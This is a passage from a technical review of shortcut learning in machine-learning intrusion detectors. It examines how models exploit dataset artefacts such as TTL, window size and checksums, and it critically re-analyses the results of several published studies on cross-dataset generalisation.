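The third bit is 0 if a packet still has its starting TTL, and it becomes 1 at the first router. It stays 1 until the packet has crossed more than 32 routers, so for most traffic it shows whether the sender was inside or outside the monitored network. In CIC-IDS-2017, the benign hosts were inside and the attackers were outside. The second bit separates Linux from Windows among packets from outside. Most of the attacks came from a Linux machine, while the distributed flood came from Windows 8.1. The two bits could divide much of the dataset into benign traffic, the distributed flood and other attacks.

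Jacobs and colleagues then removed the TTL by setting its bits to −1, nPrint's value for missing data, and retrained the model. They did the same with other prominent fields until only the TCP options were left, and the F1 score was still 0.990. A model can evidently do well on this dataset without the TTL. Measuring how much the original model relied on the TTL would require altering that field in the test data.

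The TCP options carry some of the same information as the fields that Jacobs and colleagues removed. Holland and colleagues had found that the TTL, the window size and certain option bits help identify the operating system in this dataset. Options can also contain timestamps, which may reveal the machine and the time of recording.

The option bits even indicate how many packets a flow has when there are fewer than five, because nPrint fills the features of the missing packets, including their options, with −1. One condition in the surrogate tree used these values to recognise port scans by the absence of a second packet. Most port scans in Holland and colleagues' version of the data consist of a single SYN packet, although the original recordings contain more. The model could therefore have learned an artefact of how they prepared the data.

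To test the full model elsewhere, Jacobs and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus. They labelled the traffic with alerts from Suricata, the rule-based detector, and treated a sample of flows without alerts as benign. The model's average F1 score was 0.282.

| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
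| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 |

Jacobs and colleagues report figures suggesting that the model labelled most of the denial-of-service flows as port scans, although they write that it classified most of this traffic as benign and only a few flows as port scans. A recall of 0.143 means that the model recognised about 195 port scans, and a precision of 0.120 means that it applied this label to about 1,630 flows. It misclassified only about 260 benign flows, so more than 1,150 of the false port scans must have been denial-of-service flows. The model therefore raised an alarm for most of the denial-of-service flows but mislabelled them, which is still a serious failure, though a less complete one than a recall of zero suggests.

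The campus test cannot show that the TTL was responsible, because the network, the attack tools and the labelling method all differed from those of the training data. For the port scans, Jacobs and colleagues do identify a specific cause. Most scans on the campus included a second packet, an RST from the attacker, so a model that detects scans by the absence of a second packet would miss them.

### Deleting a field or recording new traffic

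Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had more control over their data in *In Search of netUnicorn*. They trained four models to detect password guessing against a web server, using traffic from a university network, then tested them on traffic from machines hosted by several cloud providers. All four had an F1 score of 1.0 on the training data but only 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud traffic. Surrogate trees showed that the models relied almost entirely on whether the TTL was above 63. Nearly all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same TTL, so the models raised false alarms on benign traffic with a different one.

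The team compared two remedies, deleting the suspicious field and recording new traffic. For the second recording, they used more varied machines, but the models then switched to another shortcut, the server's initial window size. For the third, they made the attack tool open a new connection for each password and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. The table gives the F1 scores in the clouds.

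| Model | First recording | First, without TTL | Second recording | Second, without window size | Third recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (another neural network) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Deleting the field helped both neural networks each time, but it helped the random forest only once and never helped the boosted trees. The tree-based models may have learned other artefacts that worked just as well on the university network. Deleting a field can therefore remove a known shortcut without making the detector more reliable.

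New recordings eventually worked for all four models, but comparing them with deletion is not quite fair. Besides removing the link between window size and label, the third recording changed how the attack ran and what the benign users did, so some of the improvement may come from better training data. Recording new traffic also requires control over a test network, whereas anyone with a copy of the dataset can delete a column.

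### Staged removal between two networks

If deleting one field makes a model rely on another artefact, deleting several may help. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tried this with versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that describe flows by the same fields from NetFlow, a format in which routers export flow records. They used equal numbers of attack and benign flows from each dataset.

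They first deleted the ports and the DNS query number. They then tested each remaining field with a single threshold and investigated those with an F1 score above 0.90. This led them to three groups of suspect fields: the TTLs, the packet lengths, and the server's TCP flags together with the two maximum window sizes. They removed one group after another, each time training XGBoost, a boosted tree model, on UNSW-NB15 and testing it on both datasets.

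| Fields removed | Fields left | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTLs | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 3.4% |
| TTLs and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 1.5% |
| TTLs, packet lengths, server flags and window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 87.1% |

A model that missed nearly every attack on the other network scored almost the same on the training network as one that caught most of them.

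Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information is spread across many fields. They suggest that removing the packet lengths made things worse because the lengths also carry information useful on both networks. That is possible, but the first two models detected almost nothing, so the difference between them may not mean much. Atif and Ali never removed the server flags and window sizes on their own, so they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that these three fields caused most of the failure. They also give no transfer score for a model that kept the TTLs, so their results cannot show whether removing the TTLs helped.

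Despite its score of 0.812, the final model raised a false alarm on 27.5% of benign flows. If one flow in 100 were an attack, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Atif and Ali also chose the final set of fields by its performance on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so this dataset was no longer an independent test. Other researchers have automated this kind of selection, but a fair evaluation still requires data from a third network.

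The same 29 fields failed in the opposite direction. XGBoost trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had an F1 score of 0.073 on UNSW-NB15 and found only 3.9% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the results differ because the datasets contain different attacks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 consists largely of floods and password guessing, which produce a lot of traffic, while UNSW-NB15 has many quieter attacks. If so, removing artefacts could not have solved the problem, because the training data lacked the signatures that the model needed. Measuring recall for each type of attack would have tested this explanation, but Atif and Ali did not do this.

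They also compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model, using the final 29 fields for both. RoBERTa received each flow record as text, and they adapted it by training fewer than 1% of its parameters.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1, trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| F1, trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Recall in the same transfer test | 87.1% | 87.1% |
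| False alarm rate in the same transfer test | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| F1 on UNSW-NB15 with attacks moved 20% towards benign traffic | 0.619 | 0.968 |

RoBERTa's F1 score in the transfer test was 0.658. Half of the test flows were attacks, so a detector that raised an alarm on every flow would have scored slightly higher, at 0.667.

The last row comes from a form of test-time alteration. Atif and Ali moved each attack flow x towards the average benign flow μ, using

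x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

with ε = 0.2. They changed 23 of the 29 fields at once and corrected obvious impossibilities, such as negative byte counts. XGBoost's recall fell to 45%, while RoBERTa still detected most attacks. Surprisingly, XGBoost did better again at ε = 0.4, with an F1 score of 0.820, although the attacks then resembled benign traffic more closely. This suggests that the altered flows fell on different sides of thresholds that the trees had learned from quite different combinations of values, much as in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. The test therefore shows that XGBoost is sensitive to such changes, but not which fields it relies on or whether an attacker could produce these flows. RoBERTa's advantage is also uncertain because it rests on a single training run.

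### Behaviour without metadata

Roy and Minu ran a broader retraining experiment on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, the dataset of internet-connected devices discussed earlier. They trained four kinds of model on four sets of fields. The full set had 55 measures of flow behaviour, 12 application and protocol fields, two ports and six host identifiers. The other sets were the full set without the host identifiers, the behavioural measures alone, and the behavioural measures plus six timestamps. They ran every test with three random assignments of whole captures to training and test sets. The table gives the average macro-F1 and its standard deviation, in per cent.

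| Model | All 75 fields | Without host identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 99.3 ± 0.4 |
| Random forest | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 97.4 ± 1.2 |
| Neural network | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 84.1 ± 13.0 |
| Linear model | 89.9 ± 6.4 | 89.3 ± 6.5 | 90.6 ± 7.0 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

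Roy and Minu conclude that ports and protocol fields made the models overfit to the test network, because performance improved when they removed these fields as well as the host identifiers. The boosted trees' score rose from 88.4% to 92.6%, but this gain of 4.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so the averages do not establish it, though it could still be real. The standard deviations in each of the first two columns are almost identical, which suggests that most of the variation came from the choice of test captures and affected all models alike. The improvement would be more convincing if the behavioural measures gave higher scores in each of the three splits, but Roy and Minu report only averages and standard deviations.

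Timestamps helped the tree-based models but not the neural network, whose average recall for denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.9% to 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. These figures are consistent with nearly perfect recall in two of the splits and about 18% in the third. An artefact can therefore make a detector worse even on the network where it was trained, if the test captures come from other times.

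Roy and Minu also tried a random split of flows for the boosted trees. With behaviour alone, attack recall was higher than under the capture-level split (94.5% against 89.3%), but precision was lower (73.4% against 86.8%), as was macro-F1 (88.7% against 92.6%). With all 75 fields, recall was 13 points higher under the random split, while macro-F1 hardly differed. Comparing only macro-F1 would therefore have shown no sign of leakage. But the two splits produce different mixtures of test traffic, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in recall.

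The clearest differences are between attacks. The table shows the recall, in per cent, of models that used behaviour alone.

| Attack | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.0 |
| Scanning | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 91.9 |
| SQL injection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Password guessing | 92.8 | 98.4 | 66.0 | 28.8 |
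| False messages in MQTT, a protocol for device data | 88.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 45.9 |
| ARP spoofing | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| DNS beaconing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A detector that identifies floods or scans by the attacker's address is therefore using a shortcut that it does not need.

In ARP spoofing, the attacker sends false ARP replies so that other devices direct their traffic through the attacker's machine. Much of the intercepted traffic is ordinary, which may explain why all four models detected only about 36% of the flows. A similar share of the spoofing flows, 37.0%, came from one machine, the network's data hub. The models may therefore have detected the hub's traffic and missed that of the other victims, although Roy and Minu do not break the results down by machine. When Roy and Minu added timestamps, recall rose to 99.5% for the boosted trees, which could use the period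 of the attack to identify the remaining flows.

No model detected DNS beaconing from the behavioural fields alone. With all 75 fields, the nonlinear models had a recall of 27.8%, which Roy and Minu attribute to the attacker's IP address. The ports and application fields could also explain it, because the behavioural set lacks those too and Roy and Minu do not report recall for this attack with only the host identifiers removed. All three nonlinear models had exactly the same average recall and standard deviation, which would be surprising unless the test captures contained few distinct examples.

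Beaconing is hard to detect in individual flow records because each query looks like an ordinary DNS request. In these captures, 1,611 such flows were mixed with about 1.07 million benign ones. An infected device can be identified by its repeated queries, which a single record does not show. Roy and Minu therefore propose combining flows over time, though they did not test this. Without this, deleting the attacker's address would remove the shortcut but leave the detector with no evidence of the beaconing.

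## Testing on new attacks and other networks

If a detector has learned a shortcut from a field to the label, it should fail on traffic where that link is absent. Researchers can test this by running the trained detector on traffic recorded under other conditions. Poor performance would fit the prediction, but it may have another cause. The cause is harder to identify when many conditions change at once, so the most informative tests change as little as possible.

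### One change to a known attack

Jacobs and colleagues reproduced a random forest that recognises the attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 from flow statistics. Three of the dataset's 11 Heartbleed flows were in the test set, and the forest identified all three, for an F1 score of 1.0. In these recordings, the attacker never closed the connection between heartbeat messages, so the gaps between the server's packets added up to a long total. The flows also had very large packets, and either feature separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost perfectly.

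The team then launched 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and the same packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest missed all of them, giving an F1 score of 0. Closing the connection does not affect the leak, so a detector that had learned to recognise the leak should have caught these attacks.

The experiment does not show which feature the forest depended on, because closing a connection early shortens the flow, removes packets and adds FIN flags. Jacobs and colleagues also recorded the new attacks in their own set-up, which could have affected the result. They report no control in which they ran the attack there with the connection left open. If the forest had caught that version, the way the connection ended would clearly be the cause of the missed detections.

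The flow counts are also misleading. A detector that catches only 37% of Heartbleed attacks would still catch all three test flows one time in 20. Those three flows closely resembled the eight used for training, and the team balanced the classes by duplicating training flows, which adds no variety. The 1,000 new attacks probably resembled one another just as closely, so they are more like one new case than 1,000. They show that the forest misses one working version of Heartbleed, but not what share of real attacks it would miss.

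The result also shows that the surrogate tree extracted from the forest, which had a fidelity of 0.99 on the original data, was less faithful on flows where packet size and duration were no longer correlated. The tree identified Heartbleed by packet size alone, so it should have labelled the new attacks correctly, as their packets were of similar size.

Beltiukov and colleagues changed the attack tool instead. Their detectors had learned to recognise password guessing by a program called Patator, and they repeated the attack on the same campus network with another program, Hydra. The detectors' average F1 score was 0.84, lowered mainly by missed attacks. It rose to 0.93 after retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools. Since the network stayed the same, the change of tool is the most likely cause of the lower score. This is closer to concept drift than to a shortcut, because Patator's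 traces appear wherever someone uses it.

### Different sessions of one flood

Kostas, Just and Lones give an even simpler case in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, which studies detectors that judge each packet separately. They used IoT-NID, a dataset of attacks on household devices that stores each run of an attack as a separate session. They trained a decision tree with a single feature on one session of a UDP flood and tested it on two others. The first row of the table shows the cross-validation result, obtained by repeatedly training on most of a session and testing on the rest.

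| Tested on | F1 with packet size only | F1 with time only |
|---|---|---|
| Session 2 (also used for training) | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| Session 3 | 0.031 | 0.379 |
| Session 4 | 1.000 | 0.861 |

The attack packets are the same size in sessions 2 and 4 but a different size in session 3. The tree classified only 3.2% of the packets in session 3 correctly, and the other scores show that it gave them all the same label, presumably "benign". A flood works at many packet sizes, so the size in session 2 was only a setting.

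Sessions 3 and 4 were equally new to the model, and both tests used a capture-level split. A researcher who tested only on session 4 would have concluded that packet size is a reliable sign of a UDP flood.

### Three industrial networks

Most tests of generalisation train on one public dataset and test on another, which changes far more than one setting. Large drops in performance are common. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT, but did much worse when trained on one and tested on the other. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) tested four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The classifiers scored nearly perfectly when trained and tested on the same dataset,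 but close to chance when tested on a different one. They traced this gap to anomalies they found by plotting the data.

A study by Hakim and colleagues, published in July 2026, gives enough detail to examine such a drop. They trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial testbed, and tested them on Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. The models had only 16 yes-or-no inputs, covering the category of each port, the protocol and four TCP flags. All four had an F1 score of about 0.97 on held-out data from Edge-IIoTset. The table shows how the models did on the other two networks with the natural share of attacks. The false alarm rates are calculated from the study's reported accuracy and recall.

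| Model | Gotham: F1 / recall / false alarm rate | WUSTL: F1 / recall / false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.18 / 57% / 56% | 0.13 / 98% / 99% |
| Fully connected network | 0.25 / 58% / 36% | 0.10 / 74% / 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.19 / 46% / 39% | 0.10 / 73% / 98% |
| Recurrent network | 0.28 / 61% / 34% | 0.09 / 67% / 99% |

On WUSTL, the models raised an alarm for nearly every benign flow, and for at least as large a share of benign flows as of attacks. The decision tree had a recall of 98% because it labelled almost everything an attack.

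Hakim and colleagues attribute the failure to the port categories. The decision tree's most influential input was the absence of a destination port. The port was absent in 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL, which gives the ratios of 96 and 435 mentioned earlier. They conclude that grouping ports into broad categories moved the shortcut instead of removing it.

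The rarity of this category can explain missed attacks, but not why the models flagged 98% to 99% of benign flows on WUSTL. Missing TCP flags may be responsible for these false alarms. WUSTL's records contain no flags, so Hakim and colleagues set all four flag inputs to zero. An ordinary TCP connection always has flags, and the models may have responded arbitrarily to inputs without any. The team acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from the others, which they could do by removing the flags from all three datasets and retraining.

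### From a drop to a shortcut

A detector that does well on one network and badly on another has not necessarily learned something peculiar to the first, though this is the usual conclusion. Even a detector that uses a genuine attack signature can fail on a new dataset, for at least five reasons.

| Rival cause | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The datasets contain different attacks | Run the same attack with the same tool on both networks, or compare recall only for attacks that both contain |
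| The features were computed differently | Process both sets of packets with one flow meter and the same settings, and delete fields that either dataset lacks |
| The labels follow different rules | Relabel both datasets by one rule and check a sample by hand |
| The share of attacks differs | Sample both test sets to the same share, or compare recall and false alarm rates |
| The alarm threshold no longer fits | Compare the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a threshold, or reset the threshold with some labelled local traffic |

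Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, express part of the problem as a formula:

flow record = F(communication, network, meter configuration).

The communication, the network and the meter all influence a flow record, but an attack signature has to be in the communication. If one network's SSH server uses port 22 and another's uses port 4022, the same file download gives different records. One meter may measure durations in seconds and another in milliseconds. In the team's data, one version of UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million flow records and another has 1.6 million.

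Comparing two versions of one dataset can help isolate the effect of processing. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) explains that Lycos2017 and CIC-IDS-2017 come from the same packet recordings, but that Lycos2017 corrects wrongly calculated features and inconsistent labels. If a model trained on one fails on the other, the failure cannot be due to differences in the network or the attacks. Two of the four datasets that Cantone and colleagues used are also corrected versions of the Canadian institute's data, so their design allows similar comparisons.

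The share of attacks in the test data can by itself change the F1 score considerably. Attacks made up 10.6% of the flows in Gotham, compared with about half in the training data. If half of the Gotham flows had been attacks, the recurrent network would have scored 0.63 instead of 0.28 with the same recall and false alarm rate. Roughly half of the fall from 0.97 to 0.28 is therefore due to attacks being rarer. But 0.63 is still poor, because a detector that raises an alarm for every flow would score 0.67 on such data.

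Hakim and colleagues also tested on samples they describe as balanced. On these, WUSTL looked easier than Gotham, the reverse of the result with natural shares of attacks. However, their accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL sample. The reversal therefore comes from comparing samples with very different shares of attacks.

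Threshold shifts are easy to overlook when a detector fails on a new network. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a machine opens more than 100 connections per minute. In the lab, benign machines open about 20 and attackers about 2,000. In an office where many users share one address, the benign figure might be 150. The detector would raise an alarm for all benign traffic, although the connection rate still separates the classes perfectly and the area under the ROC curve is still 1. A new threshold would fix this failure, which doesn't involve a shortcut.

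Further training on traffic from the new network can test whether the fields are informative there. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled Gotham flows to their decision tree's training data and retrained it, its F1 score on other Gotham flows rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The 16 inputs therefore carry information about Gotham's attacks that the original tree had not learned to use. This could be because the tree had learned a shortcut or because Gotham contains different attacks. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 flows but only 0.43 with 14,805, and the convolutional network never improved.

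Apruzzese and colleagues limit the number of changes differently. Their framework, XeNIDS, separates each dataset into benign and attack traffic. It always takes the benign traffic for training and testing from the same network, so only the attacks can come from another one. This keeps the false alarm rate comparable, so a drop in performance must come from missed attacks. They distinguish ten combinations, depending on whether the attacks in training and testing come from the same network and are of the same type. The most useful combination for finding shortcuts is training on a network's own attacks and testing on the same types of attack from another network.

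Their experiments instead tested detectors on different attacks from other networks. Most performed poorly, even though the team used labelled examples to choose the best available detector for each unknown attack. Because the attack type and the network changed together, the experiments can't show how much each contributed. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) correctly objects that changing the attacks but keeping the same benign traffic is a different test from using an entirely new dataset. The difference matters to a company that wants to install a finished detector on a new network, but changing only the attacks makes it easier to find the cause of a failure.

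The other cross-network results discussed so far rarely meet these conditions. The campus test of nPrintML changed the network, the tools and the labelling method all at once, and Atif and Ali compared datasets with different attacks in their staged removal.

The first experiment of Beltiukov and colleagues comes much closer to proving a cause. They used the same attack tool and the same flow meter on the campus and in the clouds, and knew the labels because they had generated all the traffic. LIME and SHAP ranked the TTL first for all 100 decisions the team examined, which matched the surrogate trees. But the team did not check whether giving the benign cloud traffic the TTL it would have had on the campus made the false alarms disappear. If it had, that would have proved that the TTL caused them.

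### Good transfer between similar datasets

A high score on a second dataset is also ambiguous, because the two datasets may share an artefact. The UDP flood is a small example of this, since packet size worked perfectly on a new session with the same setting.

In another experiment on IoT-NID, Kostas and colleagues tested individual header fields, training on one session of an attack and testing on the next. Most fields that identify a flow did worse than in cross-validation, as expected, but the destination port worked well in both tests for Telnet password guessing. The tree labelled a packet an attack if its port was between 12 and 38, a range that includes port 23, which Telnet uses. All 176 training packets in this range were attacks. The rule would also work on another dataset of Telnet attacks if the benign traffic there avoided all these ports. Otherwise, it would raise false alarms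 on ordinary Telnet logins, FTP file transfers (port 21), SSH logins (port 22) and email delivery (port 25).

XeNIDS can also create artefacts. To extend a detector, Apruzzese and colleagues combined a network's benign traffic with attacks from other networks in both the training and the test data, and the detector performed far better. But because all the benign traffic came from the home network, any difference between the networks also distinguished the added attacks from benign traffic. As precautions, the team replaced IP addresses with a label for whether each machine was inside or outside the network, grouped the ports into categories and, in some experiments, used one program to produce flow records from all the original packets. They also warn that high detection rates can give a false sense of security if they depend on the underlying network. Adding benign traffic from the foreign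 networks to the test set would check for this directly, because a detector that had learned to recognise those networks would flag that traffic as an attack.

A second dataset is most informative if another team recorded it with different machines, tools and software. CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are a popular pair, but both come from the same institute and use the same flow meter.

### ShortcutCatcher

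Some researchers use a second dataset both to decide which fields to keep and to test the finished model. *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kılıç and Şengül, 2026) uses SHAP to select features for a detector trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for harmful fields. It needs a large training set, a smaller labelled verification set collected under other conditions and a third set for the final check.

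1. Train a model on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Use an explanation method to find the five fields on which the model relies most.
3. Delete one of these fields, train a new model without it and measure its accuracy on the verification set. Do the same for each of the other four.
4. Permanently delete the field whose removal gave the highest accuracy, even if that is lower than before.
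5. Repeat from step 2 until no fields remain, and keep the version that did best on the verification set.
6. Test this version on the third set.

ShortcutCatcher looks for fields that a model relies on heavily but that worsen its performance on another network, whereas ordinary feature selection deletes fields that the model hardly uses. It keeps deleting fields even when no single deletion helps, so it can remove two copies of the same artefact one after the other, provided that deleting a useful field would do more harm than deleting the first copy.

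The team tested the method on classifying encrypted traffic, not on detecting attacks. They had no suitable recordings from a second network, so they made a substitute from later traffic in the same dataset by replacing its IP addresses, shifting its TCP timestamps by random amounts and recalculating the checksums. The table shows the macro-F1 of a random forest, in per cent.

| Task | Held-out training data | Third set, all fields | Third set, after ShortcutCatcher |
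|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of service inside a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 Android apps, one month later | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 Android apps, other versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites, single packets | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The method roughly tripled the score on the VPN task and raised the other scores by 50% to 120%, but even the improved scores are low. Zhao and colleagues argue that these low scores show how hard the tasks are once a model can no longer use shortcuts. A better model might still score higher by making more use of the remaining fields.

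The gains depend strongly on the alterations. When the team used later traffic without altering it, the VPN score rose from 22.7% to 40.1%, but the scores for the two app datasets rose by only 4.2 and 0.2 points, and the website score did not change. Most of the improvement on these three tasks therefore came from removing fields that the team had changed themselves, and they acknowledge that this is circular.

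The method nevertheless found an artefact the team had not expected. In the app datasets, TCP checksums were among the first fields it removed. The capture program had recorded them before the clients' network cards calculated them, and all packets of a flow had the same unfinished value, which identified the flow. The datasets' creators had also recorded one app after another, so ranges of checksums and timestamps corresponded to particular apps, and the forest could recognise an app by when its traffic was recorded.

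ShortcutCatcher detected this only because recalculating the checksums had replaced the faulty values in the verification set. If both sets had contained the faulty values, the checksum could have looked like a useful field. In the VPN data, by contrast, the method found a known artefact in the TCP timestamps, and removing temporal fields helped even on later, unaltered traffic.

The verification set does not have to be large. For the 25 apps, one flow per app gave an average score of 27.1%, compared with 28.5% for ten, although results varied by several points depending on which flows the team chose. How the set differs from the training data matters more. The method will keep an artefact that both sets share, and it can delete a field for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, if the verification set contained no attacks of a certain type, a genuine signature of that attack might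 only cause false alarms there, and the method would remove it. All the rival explanations for a drop therefore also apply to each deletion.

The third set does not solve this problem, because it comes from the same conditions as the verification set. It can show that the method did more than fit a few verification flows, but not that the chosen fields will work on another network. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several verification sets that represent different networks. They also note that deleting one field at a time can miss artefacts that only work in combination.

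### New recordings instead of fewer fields

netUnicorn, the platform that Beltiukov and colleagues built, starts from the same kind of explanation but changes the data. Researchers divide an experiment into small reusable tasks, such as starting a server, guessing passwords or capturing packets, and assign sequences of tasks to groups of machines. The platform then prepares the machines and runs everything. For the password-guessing study, these included more than 40 small computers in the library, dormitories and other parts of the campus, as well as rented machines at three cloud providers.

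This makes it practical to correct a fault and record everything again. The first experiment took 80 lines of code, and the two revisions added 10 and 20 lines. After the second revision, the top features in the surrogate trees were the average size of the client's segments and two measures of how much packet lengths varied. These are plausible signs of password guessing, which sends many similar requests. Scores on the campus data fell from 1.0 to between 0.88 and 0.97, which alone would have suggested that the revisions made the detectors worse, but scores in the clouds rose.

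The team compared this approach with recording more traffic in the original way, doubling the amount each time. The table shows F1 scores in the cloud environments.

| Model | Original recording | More of the same, first round | More of the same, second round | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
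| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The first revision, which used more varied machines to fix the TTL problem, did slightly worse than the second round of unguided recording for all four models. The evidence for letting explanations guide the recording therefore comes only from the second revision, which changed more than the window size.

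The team looked at the cloud results after each revision, and the attacks there also came from Patator. The final scores show that the detectors could cope with other networks, but a later test with Hydra showed that they could not cope with other tools. The platform's main advantage here was again that the problem was easy to fix, since adding Hydra to the training traffic took six lines of code.

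## How common the problem is

The claim that shortcut learning is common in intrusion detection may mean that many datasets contain artefacts, that many published models could have used them, or that researchers have shown many models doing so. These numbers can differ greatly, because thousands of models can be trained on one flawed dataset, and models with access to the same artefact may use it to very different degrees. When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the behavioural features, recall for ARP spoofing rose from about 36% to 99.5% for the boosted trees, 65.7% for the neural network and 47.6% for the random forest. It stayed at 35.5% for the linear model, whose weights on the timestamps were small.

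### Datasets that simple thresholds can separate

In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge and colleagues examined 14 traffic datasets and three malware datasets. They applied the one-threshold test to each feature separately, then averaged the outputs of the classifiers that did better than guessing. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

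| Data | Task | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Botnet traffic | 0.50 |
| CIDDS-001 | Several attacks | 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Several attacks | 0.78 |
| CIDDS-002 | Port scans | 0.88 |
| NSL-KDD | Several attacks | 0.93 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, CIC-DoS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, pooled | Seven attack types, each tested separately | 0.84 to 0.98, but 0.57 for infiltration |
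| CIC-Darknet2020 | VPN / Tor traffic | 0.78 / 0.98 |
| CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw-2020 | Encrypted DNS / its misuse | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| CIC-Bell-DNS-EXF-2021 | Data theft through DNS | 0.85 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, corrected version | Six attack types, each tested separately | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| USB-IDS-1 | Denial of service | 1.00 |
| Three malware datasets | Malicious files and programs | 0.95 to 1.00 |

D'hooge and colleagues conclude that even the simplest models perform well or perfectly on the available datasets. That is true of the malware data, but results on the 14 traffic datasets are more mixed. Models stayed at chance on two of them and reached 0.95 on every task in only two others, USB-IDS-1 and the corrected CIC-IDS-2017. The collection's variety is also limited, because 11 of the 17 datasets come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity or rework its data, and CIC-IDS-2017 appears twice, once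 in the pool and once in its corrected version.

These scores do not measure how common artefacts are, because genuine attack signatures can also separate the classes, and D'hooge and colleagues had already deleted fields they considered shortcuts from many of the datasets. In UNSW-NB15, for example, they deleted two TTL-based features that had each scored above 0.85, and the best remaining feature scored 0.78.

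Some of the high scores still look like artefacts. In USB-IDS-1, a single threshold on the client's initial window size scored 0.999. The dataset contains four different denial-of-service attacks, and the window size depends largely on the sender's operating system, so the threshold more likely picks out the attacking machine than something the attacks share. Pooled data hint at the same problem: the combined classifiers scored 0.999 for distributed floods in the corrected CIC-IDS-2017 but only 0.842 when the floods came from three datasets. Thresholds that worked for one lab's floods evidently did not work for the others', although the pooled data also had fewer features (57 instead of 77), which may explain part of the drop.

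A score of 0.5 does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Deleting features left CTU-13 with nine and CIDDS-001 with 12. D'hooge and colleagues had earlier found that the destination port alone classified about 71% of flows correctly in each dataset.

Counting artefacts directly requires someone to inspect the traffic. *Pillars of Sand* reported simulation artefacts in 17 of 67 attack classes, and Flood's search for design smells found problems in all seven datasets examined. Together, the two studies cover eight datasets, mostly popular ones, while the survey by Goldschmidt and Chudá covers 89. Most public datasets contain emulated traffic from a testbed, so datasets outside these two studies run similar risks, but this doesn't show how many of them contain artefacts.

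### Published models with access to artefacts

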